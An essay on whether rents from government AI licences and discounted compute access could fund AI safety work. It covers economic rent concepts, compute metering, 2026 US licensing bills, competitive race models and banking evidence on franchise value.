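# Funding AI safety from licensing and compute-access rents

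## What rents are and how licences and compute access create them

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, come from a handful of companies that can afford to train them. A government can control this work by requiring a permit to build or release such a model. It can also influence who gets computing power ("compute", the chips and data-centre time used to train and run AI systems) early or below the market price. Developers who get permits or this compute earn more than they would under open competition. The people and institutions that study, test and regulate dangerous AI behaviour also need money and compute. Whether the developers' extra income could pay for that work depends first on what kind of income it is.

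### Rent, profit and charges

An economic rent is income above the minimum that would keep a firm supplying what it supplies. Ordinary profit is part of that minimum. Suppose a developer has put 2 billion dollars into data centres and model training, and its investors could earn 10 per cent a year on comparable risks elsewhere. A profit of 200 million dollars a year is the competitive return, and without it the investors would have taken their money to another industry. If the developer earns 300 million, the last 100 million is rent. A government could take all of that rent and the developer would still have reason to stay in business.

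That test gives a different result once the money is spent. Suppose the data centres are already built and the developer could sell them for only 500 million dollars. Leaving wear and tear aside, it would keep them running for anything above 50 million a year, which is 10 per cent of the sale price. The 150 million between that amount and the competitive return is a quasi-rent, a temporary return on money already sunk. A government could take both the quasi-rent and the true rent, 250 million a year in all, without customers noticing for a while, but nobody would invest the next 2 billion.

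Risk also makes rents harder to identify. If investors back four laboratories and expect three to fail, the survivor has to earn enough to cover the losses on the others, so even a very large profit may contain no rent. A developer may also earn a rent because its model is better than its rivals' models, not because of government policy. A licensing rent is only the extra profit a firm earns because the permit system keeps rivals out. Measuring it requires comparing what the firm earns with what it would have earned without the permit system, which nobody can observe.

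Fees, levies and taxes are charges that may fall on a rent or on something else. A user fee charges regulated firms for the cost of regulating them. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, usually a share of revenue, and may raise more than the regulator costs. Tax revenue goes to the treasury for general purposes unless a law earmarks it (reserves it for a stated use). The label doesn't determine who ultimately bears the charge. A fixed annual charge doesn't change a firm's most profitable price, so the owners pay it. A charge on every sale raises the cost of serving one more customer, so customers usually pay part of it.

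### How a permit or a cheap chip becomes a rent

Licences in this debate are government permits to develop or release AI models, not copyright licences. Their effect on income depends mostly on how many the government will issue.

When a licence is open to every firm that meets the safety standard, the cost of meeting the standard still deters some entrants. Prices then settle where the next applicant can just cover that cost. A large developer can spread the same testing and paperwork over more sales, so it keeps a modest margin over that applicant. This margin is about all the rent an open licence creates, because if incumbents earned much more, another qualified firm would have good reason to apply.

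A cap on licences removes that check. In a hypothetical market, the government issues only four licences, and each holder earns 100 million dollars a year above the competitive return, 400 million in all. A fifth company attracted by those earnings cannot enter, even if it could build a safe model. Economists call the extra earnings a scarcity rent. Customers fund it by paying prices that the fifth company would have undercut. The licence itself also becomes valuable. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the right to earn an extra 100 million dollars a year for ten years is worth about 614 million today, which is the most a well-informed bidder would offer for it. Licensing without a formal cap can have the same effect if the regulator approves applications slowly or at its own discretion.

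Access to compute at below-market prices also creates rents. In a second invented example, a favoured developer pays 2 dollars for a chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) that sells for 3 dollars on the open market. It uses 100 million chip-hours in a year, roughly what 11,400 chips provide running day and night. The developer gains 100 million dollars a year, and the seller gives up the same amount.

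The calculation assumes that the developer would have bought all 100 million hours at the full price, or that it can resell the hours it does not need. If it would have bought only 60 million hours at 3 dollars, it values the other 40 million at between 2 and 3 dollars each, and the gain is closer to 80 million dollars. Early access is harder to value because the gain does not appear on any invoice. A developer that gets new chips six months before its rivals may pay the list price and still gain a lot.

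### Four routes from the rent to safety work

In the simplest arrangement, each licensed firm in the first example keeps its 100 million dollars and spends some of it on its own safety research, because its managers want to or because they fear losing the licence. The state raises no revenue, so it needs no new agency to distribute funds. The firm decides what counts as safety work.

Alternatively, the state can collect the rent, by auctioning the licences or charging the holders every year, and use it to pay public bodies or outside researchers. A charge of 60 million dollars on each of the four firms would raise 240 million and leave each firm with 40 million above the competitive return. At 120 million, each firm would earn less than its investors could get elsewhere, and the charge would drive out the developers the government had licensed. Nobody knows the true rent, so the government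 has to guess how high the charge can go before this happens. The charge can also fall on hardware. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, should fund safety research.

A third possibility is payment in kind, where the state requires developers to set aside compute for safety research, inside the company or for outsiders. If the developer in the second example had to give outside researchers 5 per cent of its 100 million chip-hours, they would receive 5 million hours, worth 15 million dollars at the market price. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum compute shares for transparent safety research. Gan, who models such rules, points out that a laboratory that gives more compute to safety must take it either from paying customers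 or from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful.

Finally, the state can attach conditions to a discount. It could offer chip-hours at 2 dollars only to developers that, say, spend half the saving on safety research and admit outside testers. Because firms can refuse, the state may not need the power to tax. But in the example the public gives up 100 million dollars for 50 million dollars of safety work, which makes sense only if the discount also buys something else, such as the testers' access, or if the government meant to subsidise the developer anyway.

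### Why compute is easier to meter than other inputs

The last two routes require a government to know how much compute a developer has and to be able to withhold it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute suits this better than the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and one person's use leaves as much for everybody else. A chip is a physical object. They list four properties that follow from the hardware and the way the industry makes it:

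- Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, so the activity is hard to hide.
- An owner or a government can keep a user away from a chip, whereas a leaked algorithm stays leaked.
- Computing power comes in units that people can measure, report and verify.
- A few companies dominate key steps of production, among them chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs.

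The supply chain is also inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly to higher prices. This matters for rents as much as for control, because when factories cannot quickly make more chips, an extra buyer pushes up the price. Anyone who can decide which buyers are served first is then giving them something valuable.

American export controls show that it is easier to stop a company from owning a chip than from using one. The Commerce Department licenses sales of advanced chips to China. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped by then, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The government can therefore count chips by buyer and hold them at the border. But Chinese developers were able to rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the department did not issue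 an interim rule against this until November.

Metering also does not show whether compute is being used for safety research, which is what a safety fund most needs to know. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, Gan notes, and legitimate safety research can itself advance capability. Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, which would weaken any rule written in units of compute, and that control over compute can concentrate power.

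### Licensing proposals and the law in late 2026

OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by two dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, described a licence to deploy a model widely. A developer would earn it by showing that it met safety standards, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. The paper suggested that a second licence, to develop a model at all, might be a useful complement, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can put it to consequential use internally. Either licence could attach to the activity or to the company.

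The proposed licence was open, with no cap on the number issued, so the rent it created would come from the cost of compliance. To address this, the proposal suggested subsidies for smaller developers. It also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has the expertise it needs. It described licensing as too heavy for the models of 2023 and reserved it for systems with evidence of large-scale danger.

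American states have since imposed duties on frontier developers without requiring them to get permission to release a model. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, a demanding frontier-model bill, in September 2024, and a year later signed S.B. 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since approved S.B. 315, which requires outside audits. CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Because the state bills generally cover only developers above a high threshold of training compute, cost or revenue, they burden incumbents more than small entrants, whereas a licensing rent requires entrants to bear more of the burden.

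Federal policy has relied on voluntary cooperation, except for a June 2026 export-control directive that barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that provides for internal and external auditors.

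Most of the leading bills in Congress would let the government stop a model without requiring a licence for each one. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill is narrower because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under both bills, a company could proceed until somebody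 stopped it, so neither would keep a qualified rival out of the market.

Two proposals contain a true licence. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had written rules, and that companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. The bill has remained in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so it would reach smaller developers, for whom a charter costs more relative to their sales. The pause might also create a rent by sheltering models already on the market from newer competitors.

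Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes further. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, smaller ones would apply to a new authority funded by charter fees, and all would need new approval every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The proposal doesn't cap the number of charters, but Congress would have almost complete discretion over its approvals. If it rarely granted them, companies that already held charters would earn a scarcity rent. Jayapal has published a framework but has not yet introduced a bill.

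As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a licence to develop or release an AI model. Keith (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Two days later, the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump will still be president and is hostile to anything that might slow the industry. Until Congress passes a licensing requirement, there are no federal licensing rents, and any advantage American policy gives particular developers comes from other sources, including access to compute.

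## The case for letting a few developers earn rents and spend them on safety

Suppose two developers expect to release similar models in the same month, and one finds a fault that would take six months to study. If it stops to study the fault, its rival sells first and may keep the customers. A developer a year ahead of everyone else could do the same study and still launch first. The general case for leaving rents with a few developers is that a licence that keeps rivals out, or cheap compute that keeps one firm in front, gives the favoured firm time and money to be careful.

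### Why a close race discourages care

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) described how competition between AI companies could become a "race to the bottom". One company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and impact evaluation. Its rivals do the same to keep up, and the cuts can continue until winning is worth almost nothing. The argument depends only on the assumption that a dollar spent on responsible development adds less to speed than a dollar spent elsewhere.

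The same pressure can affect release dates. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms can release AI products too early when the first seller gains an advantage, and that this becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike. The opposite can also happen in their model, with firms holding back so that a rival does the experimenting.

Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played a stylised race and could choose between safe and unsafe development. Those who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about companies, but the result supports arguments both for and against favouring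 one firm, because the leader feels less pressure while firms without the cheap compute fall further behind.

A developer with a lead also won't necessarily use it to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing) in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. The leader pauses to protect its own future profits, and the pause can only give safety more time to catch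 up, because the leader's spending doesn't affect how fast safety advances.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to recommending protected developers. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and split scarce resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

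Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the race safer when there are few competitors, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of competitors. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that governments could combine limits on the number of competitors with support that leaves them "room to pursue both safety and new capability". Capping the number of licences and providing cheap compute would be one way to do this.

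### How the price of compute affects safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out what cheap compute does to a race. Each firm buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. If Xₚ is the compute it spends on performance and Xₛ the compute it spends on safety, its performance p and its safety s are:

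p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the firm is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. At β = 0.5, for example, four times the compute gives twice the performance.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. At θ = 2, a firm that doubles its performance while spending the same compute on safety gets a quarter of the safety. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect safety, and below zero, more capable systems are easier to make safe. The quantity s is the odds against the firm causing a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't.

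A firm's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of all the firms' performance. A firm with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. In a disaster there is no prize and each firm loses an amount d. With σ (sigma) for the probability that no disaster happens, a firm's expected payoff is:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

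If two identical firms each have safety odds of nine to one, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Each firm has an even chance of winning. If a disaster costs each firm as much as the prize is worth, each expects 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 1 = 0.215 times the value of the prize before paying for compute. A firm that moves compute from safety to performance raises its own chance of winning, while its rival bears part of the added disaster risk. Both therefore have a reason to choose less safety than they would have agreed on together. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

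When compute gets cheaper, firms buy more of it for both safety and performance. Suppose a firm multiplies all its compute by c and keeps the same split. The extra safety compute multiplies safety, s, by c^α, but performance rises by a factor of c^β, which divides s by c^(θβ). Safety is therefore multiplied by c^(α − θβ), so it improves only if θ is below α/β.

When α and β are both 0.5, more compute raises safety if θ is below 1 and lowers it if θ is above 1. Quadrupling all compute multiplies safety by about 1.41 at θ = 0.5 and halves it at θ = 2. If a firm starts with nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, its odds become 12.7 to one in the first case and 4.5 to one in the second. With two such firms, the chance of avoiding disaster starts at 81 per cent and becomes 86 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second.

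Real firms would also change the split when the price changed. Jensen and colleagues account for this by solving for each firm's best response to the other, and the threshold stays the same. Their first claim is that, among identical firms, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

The case for cheap compute across the whole industry therefore depends on an exponent that is hard to measure. Jensen and colleagues point to experiments in which scores on some safety benchmarks rise with compute in the way the model assumes. They acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of the probability of a disaster.

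### Choosing one firm to favour

A government can also give the discount to one firm. The strongest theoretical support for doing so is the paper's second claim, that making one firm's compute cheap enough can bring the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to certainty. Competitors can then no longer keep up, so the firm can win with only part of its resources and spend the rest on safety.

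In the paper's illustration of that result, one firm pays a fixed price while the other's price falls towards zero. Unless θ is low, safety first gets worse, because the favoured firm spends its early savings mostly on improving performance. Safety recovers only when the discount is so large that the other firm is no longer a serious competitor. The model doesn't include the cost of the discount to the government.

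The third claim concerns firms that differ in how productive they are at performance work. If every firm can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the weaker firm is safer, because a bigger gap would push that firm to cut corners. If θ is high enough, subsidising the stronger firm is better, because a longer lead relieves the pressure on it. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger firm is better whenever θ is above −1.

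These comparisons only rank possible recipients, and sometimes the best policy is to subsidise nobody. Jensen and colleagues consider a case in which one firm is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the recipient's price. At high values of θ, subsidising the stronger firm is safer than subsidising the weaker one, but giving no subsidy is safer than either.

Governments would probably want to favour the most careful developer. The fourth claim covers this case, using two firms with the same true ability to make systems safe, one of which overestimates how easy that is. If the overestimate is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the more careful firm. If the overestimate is smaller, subsidising the overconfident firm can be safer. The claim does not hold when every firm can cause a disaster.

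Jensen and colleagues explain the counterintuitive result with another version of the model, in which the careful firm is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Giving that firm a discount makes its riskier competitor reduce safety to compete, and the careful firm may be unable to make up for the loss. Giving the risky firm a discount eases the pressure on it to reduce safety, while the careful firm still gives up little of its own safety to compete. Under many parameter values, it is therefore better to subsidise the less careful firm.

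The size of the discount matters as much as who receives it. A very large subsidy to one firm makes disaster unlikely in this model, but a moderate subsidy to a somewhat more careful firm can reduce safety. A government that gave its most trusted laboratory a discount of 20 or 30 per cent could easily have this effect.

The claims are also less certain than mathematical theorems. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model algebraically, so they computed its equilibria for many sets of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. The model assumes that the firms and whoever sets the price know every firm's costs and beliefs. It also assumes that firms can't enter or leave the race, which is awkward because the strongest result works by making competition hopeless, and licences work by controlling entry.

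The model also assumes a fixed prize. If a firm profits from better performance apart from winning the prize, the second claim no longer strictly holds, because the favoured firm has a reason to keep pushing after its rivals have fallen behind. This plausibly applies to frontier developers, since a more capable model can do more paid work. Finally, the discount in the model comes without conditions. A contract in which a firm promises a level of safety in return for cheaper compute may be the more useful policy, but Jensen and colleagues leave such contracts to later work.

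### Fewer competitors and larger prizes

A licence cap reduces the number of competitors and raises what each remaining firm earns. Most of the argument so far concerns the reduced competition. The higher earnings can help or harm safety, depending on whether a firm has to win the race to get them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two kinds of income. A lab that survives the race has a business that is valuable whoever wins, and also a chance at a commercial prize that earlier labs are more likely to win. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5. Each lab chooses how much compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business and prize.

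In the starting case, three labs each put half their compute into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats them as illustrations, not estimates. The results change sharply with the number of labs and the size of the prize:

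| Case | Share of compute in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs, prize half of the industry's final value | 50% | 75% |
| Four labs | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, prize a quarter of final value | 8.4% | 49% |
| Three labs, prize three quarters of final value | 95% | 81% |

The 95 per cent figures are the most the model allows, because every lab spends 5 per cent on safety.

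The prize affects labs through what Gan calls the racing hurdle, the reduction in danger needed to persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. With N labs, the hurdle is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ (kappa) is the advantage of arriving a month earlier, 0.075, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. In the starting case the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, so a lab will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the accumulated danger by about 0.083.

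Now suppose that licensing doubles the value of the business each lab keeps regardless of who wins. The prize falls from half of the industry's value to a third and the hurdle drops to 5.8 per cent, which slows the race. If the same total sum goes into the prize instead, the prize rises to two thirds of the industry's value and the hurdle rises to 10.8 per cent, which speeds up the race.

A licence to keep selling current models, which every holder keeps if it meets the rules, is closer to the kind of income that slows the race. A licence for the next generation that goes only to the first qualified firm would increase the reward for winning it. The case for protecting a few developers therefore requires rents that don't depend on being first, which are hard to arrange when the most capable model attracts the most customers.

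In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute makes the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. A common rule that also limited every lab's research would bring it down to 4 per cent at the same safety share. The model can't be used to test whether richer labs would choose to spend more on safety, because it treats their safety effort as fixed and leaves out their revenue from customers.

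One careful lab doesn't change much either. If it cuts capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. The hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month when Gan starts from a lower chance of catastrophe, 25 per cent.

### Competition over ordinary failures

Competition can have the opposite effect on failures that cost the seller money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency bears the fine or the loss of reputation, so it will pay for safety training or pay the provider to do more.

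The firms in the model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs let a firm take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With four firms selling products halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, a firm that lowers its own costs gains twice as much as the industry as a whole.

But adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because it also leaves each firm with smaller sales and profits, and so with less reason to invest. In the same example, if doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, going from two firms to four lowers each firm's preferred level of safety by about an eighth. The provider can make up for this by investing more itself, because its work benefits every customer.

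In Tsoy's model, the provider is the closest equivalent to a frontier developer, and its incentives give some support to leaving rents in place. The provider may invest too little because it must bargain over its fees and other firms keep part of the benefit from a safer model. It invests more when its bargaining position is stronger. But Tsoy assumes a single provider, so the result is of little help in deciding how many there should be.

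Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. That explains most of the disagreement with the race models. An agency loses money when its chatbot misleads a customer, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have been customers of the firm that caused it. Competition may therefore lead firms to reduce the errors their customers notice but do less to protect everyone else.

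### A licence as something to lose

Besides giving a firm room to be careful, a rent can give it future profits that it would lose along with its licence. The present value of those profits is called franchise value. A firm stays careful if its gain from cutting corners is smaller than the franchise value multiplied by the chance of losing the licence.

Suppose a developer's licence brings in 20 million dollars a year, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the developer values a dollar received next year at 90 cents today, and a dollar received the year after at 81 cents. The licence's franchise value is then 20 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 180 million dollars. A less patient developer with a discount factor of 0.5 values the same licence at only 20 million.

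If skipping a safety test carries a one-in-ten chance of losing the licence, the patient firm won't skip one to save less than 18 million dollars, but the impatient firm will skip one to save anything over 2 million.

This argument supports letting firms keep the rent as well as creating it. In the earlier example of four capped licences, a rent of 100 million dollars a year makes each licence worth 900 million to its holder, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and a rent that lasts indefinitely. A yearly charge of 60 million would cut that to 360 million, so each firm would have 540 million less to lose.

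A catastrophe could also destroy the rent even if no regulator acts. This is why, in Gan's model, labs take less risk when they have business they would keep whichever lab wins. The effect is weaker than it should be because each lab ignores the losses its risk-taking imposes on other labs and the public.

Franchise value gives a firm a reason to avoid faults that would make it lose its licence, but no particular reason to fund research into dangers that the regulator doesn't test for, or research whose results would help competitors. A protected developer might fund such work for other reasons, as some regulated monopolies have.

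### The evidence from banks

Economists have studied this mechanism most closely in banking, where governments limit entry and insure deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. If a gamble succeeds, the owners keep the profit, and if it fails badly enough, the insurer covers the loss. A valuable charter discourages such gambles because the owners also lose the bank's future profits if it fails.

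Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) model this choice over time in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. Bizzotto (2016) sets out the steps in lecture notes titled *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*. Liberalisation increases competition, so banks offer depositors higher interest, which reduces the banks' profits.

Lower profits can change a bank's behaviour. For example, a bank takes 100 dollars in deposits at 4 per cent interest and can make safe loans that return 106 dollars, for a profit of 2 dollars a year. It could instead choose a gamble that returns 110 dollars four times in five and 80 dollars otherwise. The gamble returns only 104 dollars on average, but the bank would keep 6 dollars if it won, and the insurer would cover the losses if it lost. The bank's expected profit this year would rise from 2 dollars to 4.80.

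At a discount factor of 0.9, the charter is worth 18 dollars. A one-in-five chance of losing it has an expected cost of 3.60 dollars, more than the 2.80 the bank would gain this year by gambling, so the bank makes the safe loans. Suppose competition then raises the deposit rate to 5 per cent. The safe profit halves to 1 dollar, the charter is worth 9 dollars, and the expected cost of losing it falls to 1.80. The gamble now adds 3 dollars to this year's expected profit, so the bank takes it.

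Regulators can require bank owners to put more of their own money at risk, which makes gambling less attractive. Hellmann and colleagues point out that these capital requirements also raise the bank's costs and reduce its franchise value, which makes gambling more attractive. They conclude that regulators could do better by adding a ceiling on deposit rates, so that banks keep more profit. Expensive safety duties could have the same mixed effect on AI developers. That doesn't make the duties a bad idea, but part of their benefit may be lost.

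The best-known empirical test is Keeley (1990), *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. American deposit insurance had worked well for most of its fifty years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Keeley attributed these problems to stronger competition, which had reduced the value of bank charters and led banks to choose riskier assets and hold less capital. The working-paper version (Keeley 1988) used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, comparing them with one another and over time.

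Keeley found that measures of bank risk rose as charter values fell, as the franchise-value argument predicts. This doesn't settle the cause, because good management could both raise a bank's market value and lower its risk of failure. Many later studies also found that banks with valuable charters took fewer risks, but the results overall are mixed.

Boyd and De Nicolo's 2005 paper, *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, challenged the theory itself. In the earlier models, banks chose how risky their assets were, but with ordinary loans the borrower makes much of that choice. A bank with market power charges higher interest, which gives borrowers a reason to take bigger risks. More competition can therefore make banks safer by lowering interest rates on loans.

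An example with invented numbers illustrates their point. A business borrows 100 dollars and can choose a safe project that returns 120 dollars or a risky one that returns 121.50 dollars nine times in ten. If the risky project fails, the lender takes whatever is left and the owner gets nothing. At 5 per cent interest, the owner expects to keep 15 dollars from the safe project and 14.85 dollars from the risky one, and so chooses the safe project. At 10 per cent, the figures are 10 dollars and 10.35 dollars, so the owner chooses the risky project.

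A similar problem could arise with AI. If licensed developers charged high prices, the firms that build products on their models would have less money for the safety work they do. In Tsoy's model, too, firms with higher basic costs invest less in safety. So even if a rent made the developer more careful, it could make its customers less careful.

Risk is also harder for a regulator to observe at an AI developer than at a bank. Supervisors can close a bank when its recorded capital falls too low, so its owners know roughly what would make them lose the charter. No comparable number shows how close an AI developer is to a disaster. The banking evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that firms protect valuable licences, but gives much weaker support to the idea that protecting AI developers from competition would prevent catastrophes.

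### Short races and indispensable firms

Franchise value depends on the licence continuing to matter, and some developers expect the decisive part of the race to be brief. If a licence pays 20 million dollars a year and becomes irrelevant after 18 months, it can bring in at most 30 million more, even before discounting. Uncertainty about how long the licence will matter also lowers its value. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 that sees a 44 per cent chance each year of the licence becoming worthless will value it at about 20 million dollars, as the impatient firm does.

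The threat of losing a licence could still deter a firm in a short race if the firm needed the licence to collect the prize. But the firm would then be risking the same prize it hoped to win by cutting corners. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start raises that chance to 55 per cent. If a lab gained that year by skipping tests and then faced a 40 per cent chance of exclusion, its chance of winning and collecting the prize would be 0.55 × 0.6, or about 33 per cent, roughly the same as if it had done the tests.

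If we ignore the added risk of catastrophe, the regulator would have to catch and exclude such a lab at least 40 per cent of the time to deter it. This threshold is the same whether the prize is worth 1 billion dollars or 100 billion, because a larger prize raises the gain from cheating and the loss from exclusion in the same proportion. Deterring a smaller violation, such as one that gives a head start of one month, would require only about a 5 per cent chance of exclusion.

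The regulator must also be willing to carry out the threat. If only four firms have licences, and hospitals, banks and the armed forces rely on one of them, closing it would do a lot of damage and leave its customers with three sellers, and the firm's managers know this. Suppose a regulator would catch half of all skipped tests but revoke the licence in only one in ten of the cases it caught. The chance of revocation is then 5 per cent, so the threat of losing a licence worth 180 million dollars deters only violations that save less than 9 million. A tight cap on licences raises the profit at stake, but it also makes each firm harder to replace.

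Smaller penalties would be more credible. A regulator could suspend one model, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, without closing the company that built it. If the government provides cheap compute, it could withdraw the discount for a year and restore it once the developer fixed the problem. In the earlier example of discounted chip-hours, losing the discount would cost the developer up to 100 million dollars, but its customers could keep using the models it had already released.

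## The case for charging licensed developers to fund public safety bodies

A developer with a valuable licence has a reason to avoid accidents, but it also decides what its safety researchers study and whether they publish the results. It may lose money if a finding delays its product. A government can instead collect part of the rent and use it to pay testers and researchers who don't work for the developer.

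A compulsory charge could benefit the firms that pay it. Suppose a study would cost $10 million and save each of four licensed developers $6 million by preventing failures. None would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to fund it. Charging each developer $2.5 million would cover the cost and leave all four $3.5 million better off. People outside the industry would also benefit if the study prevented harm to them.

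Supporters also argue that developers should pay because they create the risk and because they profit from the licence. These two reasons can lead to different payers, since the developer of a dangerous model may earn no rent, and a company that trains no models can earn rent from owning scarce chips. The US Senate applied the first reason to electricity in November 2026. It voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would make data centres needing more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

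### Fees for regulators and testing bodies

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, proposes an independent federal agency in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The agency could charge fees to the companies it regulates, an idea ControlAI takes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which collects fees from drug companies. ControlAI expects fees to align incentives and speed up the regulator's decisions.

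The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, data centres to run more than 10^17 operations per second, and software companies to build applications on a licensed model. A data centre just above its threshold would take more than three years to complete the smallest training run that requires a licence, so many of the companies paying fees would be far from the frontier. ControlAI doesn't propose an amount or a way to divide the fees among the three groups. The money would pay for safety work, as the agency would set standards, monitor models and study threats with its own staff.

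In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test the most capable models. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that regulates American brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC would also oversee the AI body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026).

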